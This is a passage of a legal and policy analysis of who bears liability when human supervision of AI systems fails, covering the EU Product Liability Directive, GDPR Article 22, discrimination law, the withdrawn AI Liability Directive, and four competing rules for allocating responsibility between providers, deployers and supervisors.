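By August 2026, only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished transposing the directive into national law, according to the law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026). Twelve other countries had prepared drafts, and seven had taken only initial steps. Reed Smith knew of no public progress in Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal or Spain.

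Germany has since joined the three. Its parliament passed the law on 8 October and the government published it on 27 October (Januschewsky 2026, *Neue Produkthaftung*). Nicolas (2026, *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht*) expects German courts will have to work out when a software error gives people a claim. Austria will probably miss the deadline. On 4 December it had a ministry draft, but the government had not sent a bill to parliament (Januschewsky 2026).

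A directive does not by itself impose duties on private companies. If a country is late in putting the Directive into national law, an injured person will have to rely on its existing law, which its courts must interpret in line with the Directive as far as possible. They may also be able to claim damages from the state for the delay.

Even countries that meet the deadline will differ somewhat. A survey by the law firm Covington (2025, updated August 2026) found that Germany, Denmark and several others were keeping the development risk defence, while Finland's draft did not include it. Finland and Sweden proposed wording that may make it easier to show that proof is too difficult, but Reed Smith doubts that the Directive allows this.

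### Lost jobs and refused loans

The Directive does not help most people wrongly rejected by hiring or credit software. It covers death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data not used for work. Under its recitals, purely financial loss, privacy infringements and discrimination do not by themselves create liability. A nurse who loses a job because the software misread her registration has lost income, which the Directive does not cover on its own.

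A narrow exception is possible, because personal injury includes medically recognised damage to psychological health. If a rejection made the nurse ill, she could claim for the illness by arguing that the software was defective. She would have to show that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect, which is awkward to argue about a product that ranks CVs. Compensation would cover the consequences of the illness, not the lost job.

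The Directive leaves other routes open. Discrimination law is the strongest if the mistake relates to a protected characteristic such as sex, ethnic origin, age or disability. If the nurse establishes facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. The Court of Justice held in *Dekker* in 1990 that a woman refused a job because of her sex need not prove that the employer was at fault. The hospital therefore cannot defend such a claim by saying its recruiter could not have noticed what the software was doing.

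If a seemingly neutral rule puts one group at a disadvantage, the hospital may still try to justify it as a proportionate way of achieving a legitimate aim. A deduction for career gaps would be hard to justify if the gaps don't predict how well someone will nurse. Discrimination law does not cover random mistakes, so if the software misreads two-column CVs from all kinds of applicants, the nurse needs another basis for her claim. EU law also prohibits discrimination on fewer grounds in credit than in employment.

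Data protection law applies surprisingly well to cases where supervision was never feasible. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. Under guidelines from the EU's data protection authorities, token human involvement does not exempt a decision from this rule. The more a design prevents review, the easier it is to argue that the decision was solely automated. In 2023, the Court of Justice held in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders rely heavily on it.

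People can claim compensation under the GDPR for financial loss and other harm, such as distress, but they must prove that a breach of the regulation caused it. To claim for a lost job, the nurse would need evidence that a proper review would have changed the result. She would normally claim against the hospital, because it decides why and how her data is used. The software provider often processes the data on the hospital's behalf. It is then liable only if it breaches the GDPR's duties for processors or departs from the hospital's lawful instructions, and it can supply a poor oversight interface without doing either.

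The nurse can also sue under national rules on fault, but these vary. German negligence law, for example, does not normally cover purely financial loss, although she can claim for a breach of a statute meant to protect people like her. It is unsettled whether the AI Act's oversight duties count as such a statute. Even if they do, she has to prove the breach and show that she lost the job because of it.

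### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the Commission proposed the AI Liability Directive, which would have made those fault claims easier to prove. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and presume, under certain conditions, that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The relevant faults included a provider's failure to design for effective human oversight and a deployer's failure to follow the instructions or to suspend the system when it should have.

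The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of its effort to simplify EU law. National fault claims stayed as they were, with no common EU rules to help claimants prove them. The new product liability rules give claimants similar help with evidence, but they don't cover someone who has lost only a job or a loan.

The withdrawn proposal would not have helped every applicant, though. It did not create a right to compensation where national law provided none. Its recitals also excluded harm from a human decision if the AI had only given advice that the person took into account. A provider could have argued that a recruiter who approved a ranking had made such a decision. The proposal would have been more useful to applicants whom software rejected before anyone saw their applications.

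Some members of the European Parliament want the withdrawn AI liability proposal back. *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialists and Greens called for new liability rules at a debate in October 2026, while the centre-right argued that the AI Act was enough. That argument is weak in the case of the rejected nurse, since she would receive no money from a fine under the AI Act. In an interview in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the Socialist member Brando Benifei discussed the gaps left by the withdrawal. The Commission had not proposed a replacement by early December.

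### Contracts that move the cost

A provider and a deployer can agree in advance who will bear the cost of a claim, commonly through an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to reimburse the other for certain losses. For example, a software company might require a hospital to reimburse it for any claim arising from "inadequate human oversight". The hospital should ask for an exception for design faults, because otherwise it could have to pay claims over software that no reviewer could have supervised.

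Such a clause cannot reduce what the injured person receives, because Article 15 of the Directive prevents a manufacturer from limiting its liability to the victim by contract. Suppose a patient wins €900,000 from a provider, and the hospital has agreed to reimburse the provider up to €300,000. The provider still owes the patient €900,000. If the clause applies, the hospital then reimburses €300,000 and the provider bears the other €600,000. If the hospital can't pay, the provider bears that loss too.

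A contract also cannot transfer the AI Act's duties, so a provider must still design for oversight even if it makes the customer promise to supervise the system. National law may prevent one company from passing a regulatory fine on to another, and it often limits clauses that excuse intentional wrongdoing. German courts can strike down unfair standard terms even in contracts between businesses, which could help a hospital that had no chance to negotiate.

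The Directive allows a company that builds a small firm's software into its own product to agree not to recover damages from that firm if the software proves defective. The victim can still sue either of them. The German and Slovak drafts left this rule out, and Germany explained that its ordinary contract law already made it unnecessary (Covington).

Contracts matter even more for losses that the Directive does not cover. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan leaves customers to bear the losses from its AI agent. A customer who lost only money could not rely on the Directive and would depend on the contract, other laws and any limits that national law places on such terms.

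### Too few people to review job applications

In the earlier example, a hospital gave one recruiter a day to check 600 applications with well-designed software. An authority could fine the hospital for not giving her enough support, if national law allows it. It could also require the hospital to correct the way it uses the software. The provider has probably done nothing wrong, unless it stated in its instructions that one person could handle the work.

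A rejected nurse cannot claim under the product liability rules, because she suffered no harm that those rules cover and the software was not defective. Her claim is against the hospital. If the ranking disadvantaged her because of her age, she can use discrimination law. If the recruiter approved hundreds of rankings without looking at them, she can also argue under data protection law that the decision was in effect automated. Without discrimination or a data protection breach, she depends on national rules on fault and may receive no compensation.

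### A hiring system that nobody could review

Now the software rejects the bottom 500 applicants before anyone can open the list, and the hospital cannot change this. On the strict reading of Article 14, an authority can fine the provider and order it to correct or withdraw the product. The hospital may also have breached its duty to suspend use.

The nurse is hardly better off, however. The provider caused the problem, but her clearest claims are still against the hospital, which was the employer that rejected her and was responsible for her data. Article 22 of the GDPR gives her a stronger claim than in the understaffing case, because no person took part in the rejection. The hospital could try to recover its costs from the provider under their contract, but an indemnity might leave it to pay everything.

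The EU rules match responsibility to control least well here. The regulator can act against the provider that built the faulty system, but the rejected applicant usually can't. If the hospital pays her, the provider bears the cost only when the hospital has a contractual right to recover the money and can afford to pursue the claim.

### Medical alerts that come too late

In another invented case, a hospital uses software to watch for internal bleeding after surgery. Staff need 15 minutes after an alert to prevent permanent injury, but the software gives them only six. A patient suffers brain damage that a timely alert would have prevented, and the loss is €900,000. The provider put the software on the market after 8 December 2026, and the country concerned has adopted the new rules.

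The patient can claim under the Directive because she has suffered a personal injury. The software exists to prevent harm, so its failure counts towards a finding that it was defective. She can ask for the provider's test data on alert timing. EU medical device law requires patient monitors to have appropriate alarms for life-threatening situations, and a breach of that requirement would let the court presume a defect. From August 2028, a breach of Article 14 could also allow that presumption if the AI Act covers the system.

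The provider might reply that no technology could have detected the bleeding sooner. That could be a good defence if the provider had never suggested that staff would have time to act, because people cannot expect more safety than it could reasonably promise. The defence would be much weaker if the provider had sold the software as a replacement for the nurses' regular checks, since the hospital would then have given up a working safeguard for software that could not give staff time to act.

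Suppose the ward was also short of staff, and the nurse took 20 minutes to arrive. If even the fastest team could not have prevented any of the injury in six minutes, the shortage made no difference, and the provider alone caused the harm. If a faster team could have prevented part of the injury, the hospital contributed to that part. The provider would still owe the patient the full €900,000 but could seek a contribution from the hospital under national law.

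The result changes if the software gave 25 minutes' warning and the nurse arrived after 20, leaving too little time for treatment. Staff with a normal workload could have treated the patient in time, so the alert was probably early enough and the product was probably not defective. The patient would then have to sue the hospital under national law, and might have to prove that the hospital was careless to leave the ward so short of nurses.

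## Competing rules for who should answer

Under EU law, an injured patient can claim full compensation from the provider, but a rejected nurse usually has to pursue the hospital. A jury in Miami divided the loss by percentages. These outcomes depend on the country and the kind of harm, and they don't settle who ought to answer when supervision fails. Legislators, lawyers and philosophers have defended four different rules. Under the first, the supervisor answers for what she was supposed to catch. Under the second, the designer answers whenever a competent and supported supervisor could not have caught the failure. Under the third, each party answers for the causes it controls. Under the fourth, the victim can recover everything from either party, and the two then divide the cost.

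### The supervisor answers

Aviation has the clearest version of this rule. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for an aircraft and the "final authority" on its operation. Elish (2019) notes in *Moral Crumple Zones* that courts have consistently upheld it, although autopilots now do most of the flying. The rule keeps responsibility and authority together, and everyone knows beforehand who has to act. The pilot has also accepted the job, is closest to the danger, and has more reason to stay alert if she can't blame the autopilot.

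Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would set similar rules for AI in the professions. According to her office's *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025), doctors, lawyers, engineers and financial advisers who use AI would keep their legal duty to verify its output and stand behind their advice. The bill, whose text is on the U.S. Congress website, would protect developers from civil liability for errors their product makes when such a professional uses it for a client, provided they publish information about the product and keep it up to date. By June 2026 the bill had not left committee, according to PolicySoup's *RISE Act of 2025*.

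The case for the rule is good when the supervisor is a professional who can refuse to use the tool, such as a doctor. The patient chose the doctor, not the software company. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, accept that a person may fairly bear responsibility if she has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A recruiter with 48 seconds per application lacks the time, and one who sees only a score lacks the information.

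Baum and colleagues defend a rule that does not depend on fault. In their view, a person who puts an AI agent to work must answer for harm within her role even if she set its rules well and inspected its work, because she had an earlier chance to take precautions. They use "answer" to mean that she owes the people affected an account, which may be a justification, an excuse or an apology. They do not say that she deserves blame, and they leave open who must pay.

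The argument about alertness is weaker. Fear of blame may make a recruiter open an application she would have skipped, but she still cannot open one that the software has hidden, and fear does little to stop her attention from fading over hours. Level 2 drivers already have a stronger reason to watch the road than any court could give them, because they could be hurt in a crash, yet George McGee had 23 lockouts in three months.

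### Blame for a system the supervisor barely controlled

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish, an anthropologist, uses "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but absorbs the blame when it fails, and so protects the system's reputation.

Elish's first case is the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979. A relief valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct gauge of the water level, so the operators relied on readings from another tank, which stayed full. Thinking there was too much water, they shut off the emergency pumps, and over a third of the core melted. Within two weeks, a front-page headline attributed the accident mainly to "human error". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse. But other people had designed the control room, and managers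 had kept the reactor running for weeks despite trouble with one of its pipes. The repair of that pipe set off the accident.

In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France Flight 447, and the autopilot handed over to the pilots. One of them pulled the nose up until the plane stalled. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. At very steep angles the computer treated its readings as invalid and stopped the stall warning, so the warning came back whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose. All 228 people on board died. Airbus had already begun replacing sensors of that type because of icing, but American news reports concentrated on the pilots.

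Elish blames certification for part of this. Regulators approve an autopilot as software, and it counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover then goes badly, the pilot is the only part of the system that can officially have failed. The AI Act's internal check could have the same effect, because a provider can complete it without watching anybody use the product.

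The operator doesn't always take the blame. In the 1980s, the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses while its display indicated that it had delivered no dose. The public blamed the manufacturer. Elish points out that these accidents took months of inquiries to come to light, and that the technician could not have known about the fault. This suggests that supervisors are most at risk of unfair blame when they had some information and some power, but not enough of either.

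Elish studied how the press and the public, mainly in America, assign blame, not legal liability. A few famous accidents can't show how common the pattern is, but experiments give her some support. *Semi-Autonomous Cars*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, reports a study that asked almost 5,000 people about crashes in which a driver and a semi-automated car had both made mistakes. The respondents blamed the driver more. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) had people oversee an AI system that gave them six, four or two ways to intervene, or just one. Participants with fewer options did not hold the AI or its developer any more responsible.

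### The designer answers if nobody could have supervised

If supervision was infeasible by design, the designer was the one who could have prevented the harm. Tschider's *Humans Outside the Loop* makes a broader proposal, that American law should move liability from the people in the loop to those outside it. She argues that contracts limiting liability and AI companies' distance from the harm obscure where a problem began and make victims less likely to recover compensation.

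*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a reviewer who reviews 300 of an AI agent's proposals a day and approves harmful ones along with the rest. In an eight-hour day, she has 96 seconds for each. The book treats her approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed. If the agent's designer made that pace unavoidable, the designer should answer for the failure. If her employer chose it to save the cost of a second reviewer, she still shouldn't take the blame, but the designer may have done nothing wrong.

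*Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen) suggests that courts treat driving software as a "Computer Driver", which they could find negligent if it drove less carefully than an attentive, unimpaired person. Courts would not need to examine the code. *The Awkward Middle for Automated Vehicles* (Widen and Koopman, 2023) calls for clear rules on when responsibility passes from the computer to the person, and warns that without them the complexity of the interaction could shield companies from liability too broadly. The negligence test works better for driving than for hiring, because people largely agree on what a careful driver does, but not on which nurse a careful recruiter would have shortlisted.

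The designer rule doesn't cover cases where supervision was possible but the system was poorly designed for it. An attentive driver could have stopped McGee's car, so on a literal reading Tesla would have owed nothing in *Benavides*. A provider might also escape liability by adding a veto period just long enough for a very alert person to use. Courts could prevent this by asking what ordinary people can manage over a whole shift.

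### Each party answers for the causes it controls

Teichmann would allocate duties under the AI Act by foreseeability, benefit and capability as well as control. The foreseeability principle would assign duties to whoever can reasonably foresee and prevent the harm. He applies these principles to regulatory duties, but they could also guide a court dividing damages. His approach fits research on automation bias, which Laux and Ruschemeier explain has causes on both the provider's and the deployer's side.

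Crootof and colleagues criticised the 2021 draft of the AI Act for separating the companies that build systems from those that use them, which left nobody responsible for the person and machine as a whole. The final Act added staffing and training duties for deployers, which answers part of the criticism. But some accidents result from how the two sides interact. The captain of the warship USS *John McCain* stopped trusting a navigation system that kept failing and often ran it in a backup mode, which switched off safeguards that could have prevented the ship's accident. It is hard to say how much of the accident was due to the unreliable system and how much to the captain's way of coping with it.

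Sometimes neither the provider nor the deployer controls the cause of an oversight failure. Many American states require doctors to consult an algorithmic score before prescribing opioids. The developer insists that the score does not replace the doctor's judgement, but a doctor who overrules it risks prosecution. The state created that pressure, yet a rule that divides all responsibility between provider and deployer would blame one of them for it.

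### The victim recovers in full from either

Lawyers call this joint and several liability. The victim can collect the whole amount only once, and a company that pays more than its share can claim the excess from the other. EU product liability law already makes manufacturers, but not deployers, liable in full.

The argument for the rule is that the victim usually chose neither company and knows least about what went wrong. The companies have a contract, records and often insurance, so they are better placed to argue about each one's share of the liability. In *Grounding the case for a European approach*, Bertolini and Riccaboni (2020) would simplify matters further for automated driving by naming one responsible party in advance, which they call a "one-stop-shop".

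Baum and colleagues offer a moral basis for full recovery when they write that responsibility is "not a pie". If a provider's mechanism failed and the person using the agent must also answer for the harm, each is fully answerable, and holding one responsible does not reduce what the other owes. They are discussing explanations rather than money, so their argument supports full recovery but does not establish it.

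A provider responsible for 5 per cent of the harm could end up paying for all of it. That is harsh, but if the other company is bankrupt, the alternative is for the victim to bear 95 per cent of a loss she did nothing to cause. That harshness would be a decisive objection to a rule that charged a company with no fault in its product or conduct. Such a rule would be a form of insurance, which a public fund could provide more fairly.

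### What each rule rewards

The supervisor rule gives designers a poor incentive. Crootof and colleagues argue that if liability falls on the person involved at the moment of harm, designers benefit from putting someone there, even if that person cannot effectively change the outcome. Regulation can have a similar effect. In the United States, some medical software is not reviewed as a medical device if its developer intends professionals to be able to check the basis for its recommendations. The team behind Duke University's Sepsis Watch worked with officials to ensure it qualified as decision support.

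Under the designer rule, a provider has a strong reason to avoid building something that nobody can supervise, but little reason to improve a design that barely passes. Under the control rule, every improvement can help the provider, because a clearer display or a better warning should reduce its share of the damages. Full recovery keeps that incentive when the companies divide the damages between them. It also gives a provider a reason to care who its customers are, since it may have to cover the share of an understaffed hospital that is short of money.

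For deployers, the effect of making the supervisor answer depends largely on whether "the supervisor" means the recruiter or the hospital. A hospital that can pass the blame to its recruiter has less reason to hire a second one. A hospital that must itself answer will take more care over staffing, but it will also pay for design faults that no amount of staff could fix. The designer rule protects a careful hospital from paying for those faults, but it also protects a hospital that knew supervision was impossible and carried on, unless the law adds a duty to stop. The control rule distinguishes these two hospitals best. Full recovery distinguishes them only when the companies divide the loss among themselves, and it protects a careful hospital from the victim's claim only if liability requires fault.

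### Proof when the provider holds the logs

The supervisor rule is the easiest to apply, because a claimant mainly has to show who was supposed to be watching. This helps claimants who can't afford a long case.

To use the designer rule, a claimant must show what a competent supervisor could have done, but the provider may hold the tests and logs needed to show it. If the provider withholds them, a court could presume that supervision was infeasible, much as EU law presumes a defect in that situation. An expert can also test the product if the version that caused the harm still exists. The control rule needs the most evidence because a court must establish and quantify both parties' contributions.

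Full recovery leaves most of that work until after the victim has her money. She still has to prove that the company she sues is liable, but she doesn't have to prove how much the other contributed. If the provider then wants a contribution from the hospital, it has a reason to produce its logs, at least where they help its case. It's uncertain how well courts would handle this for AI agents. According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, no court has yet divided responsibility between the organisation behind an agent and the person reviewing it.

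### Whether liability discourages useful products

Business groups, including the trade associations supporting Tesla's appeal, argue that liability makes companies withhold useful technology. This argument has some merit. Suppose medical software prevents ten injuries a year and causes one. If the provider must pay for the one injury but earns only a small fee for preventing the ten, it may withdraw a product that does more good than harm. This risk is greatest under the designer and full-recovery rules.

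However, somebody pays for the injury under every rule. If the doctor has to pay for errors she can't detect, she has a reason not to use the software, so protecting developers can also hold back a useful product. Crootof and colleagues note that developers who can leave liability with doctors also have a reason not to build software that diagnoses on its own. IDx-DR is one of the few systems that do, and its maker carries malpractice insurance for that reason. This shows that a company can accept the liability and still sell its product, though one example proves little about the market.

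Some of the innovation argument is about uncertainty rather than how much companies would have to pay. Senator Lummis's office promises developers predictable standards. Bertolini and Riccaboni also think existing law delays innovation, but they would settle in advance who pays. A company can insure against a known liability more easily than against an unpredictable jury, so this concern supports a clear rule, whether or not that rule favours developers. The concern counts most against the control rule, because nobody can know the percentages beforehand.

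### Who goes without compensation

Suppose a clinic wrongly rejects a nurse, who loses €60,000 in earnings. The software's confusing display contributed 70 per cent to the mistake and the clinic's understaffing 30 per cent. A properly supported recruiter would have caught it. The table applies each rule as a general principle, regardless of current law. It assumes that the clinic answers for its recruiter and for anything the designer rule does not cover.

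| Rule | If both companies can pay | If the clinic is bankrupt |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor answers | €60,000 from the clinic | Nothing |
| Designer answers if supervision was infeasible | €60,000 from the clinic | Nothing |
| Each answers for its causes | €42,000 from the provider and €18,000 from the clinic | €42,000 from the provider |
| Full recovery from either | €60,000 from whichever she sues | €60,000 from the provider |

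If the software had instead rejected the nurse before anyone could see her application, the provider would owe the full €60,000 under every rule except the supervisor rule. The choice between the control rule and full recovery therefore matters mainly in mixed cases.

Under the RISE Act, an injured patient might recover nothing even if the doctor and the AI developer could both pay. Suppose the doctor checks an AI diagnosis as carefully as the law requires but cannot detect the error. She has not been negligent, and the developer is immune if it published the required information. None of the four rules helps an applicant who never finds out that software wrongly rejected her.

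### Supervision as a condition of sale

All four rules apply after someone has suffered harm, and a profitable company might pay the damages and carry on. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, would intervene earlier. He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. The evidence suggests that people can't do the oversight these policies expect, yet the policies make flawed algorithms look acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid accountability by pointing to the person in charge. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) reports his point that overseers have many cases to review on tight schedules.

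Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to give evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with democratic approval. Public approval makes less sense for a furniture company's hiring software, but the requirement for evidence would suit private companies just as well.

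Crootof and colleagues call a related mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for a machine's weaknesses and assume they will get the best of both. Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to decide first what the person is for, which may be to correct errors, to let someone be heard by a human, or to slow a process down. A recruiter whose job is to listen to rejected applicants should not have to answer for a scoring error she had no way to find.

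Supporters of human oversight can reply that imperfect supervision may still be better than none. In 1983, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a computer's warning of American missiles was probably a false alarm and, against orders, did not respond with force. The programmers who checked AI-written code missed most of its hidden defects but caught some.

But supervision can make things worse. EDRM's *Robophobia* (2022) quotes the law professor Woods, who says there is considerable evidence that keeping people in the loop sometimes removes the benefits of automation or does active harm. Expecting reviewers to catch errors can also lead a company to release a worse product. Suppose its software makes 100 errors that would each harm one person. If reviewers catch 30 of them, 70 people are still harmed. Had the company expected no reviewers, it might have improved the software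 until it made only 50 errors.

The reply therefore holds when somebody has measured how much the supervisors catch and the system is safe enough at that rate. It does not justify selling a system that is safe only if reviewers catch nearly everything, when they actually catch a third. It also does not apply to software that acts before anyone can see what it is doing, because then there is no supervision.
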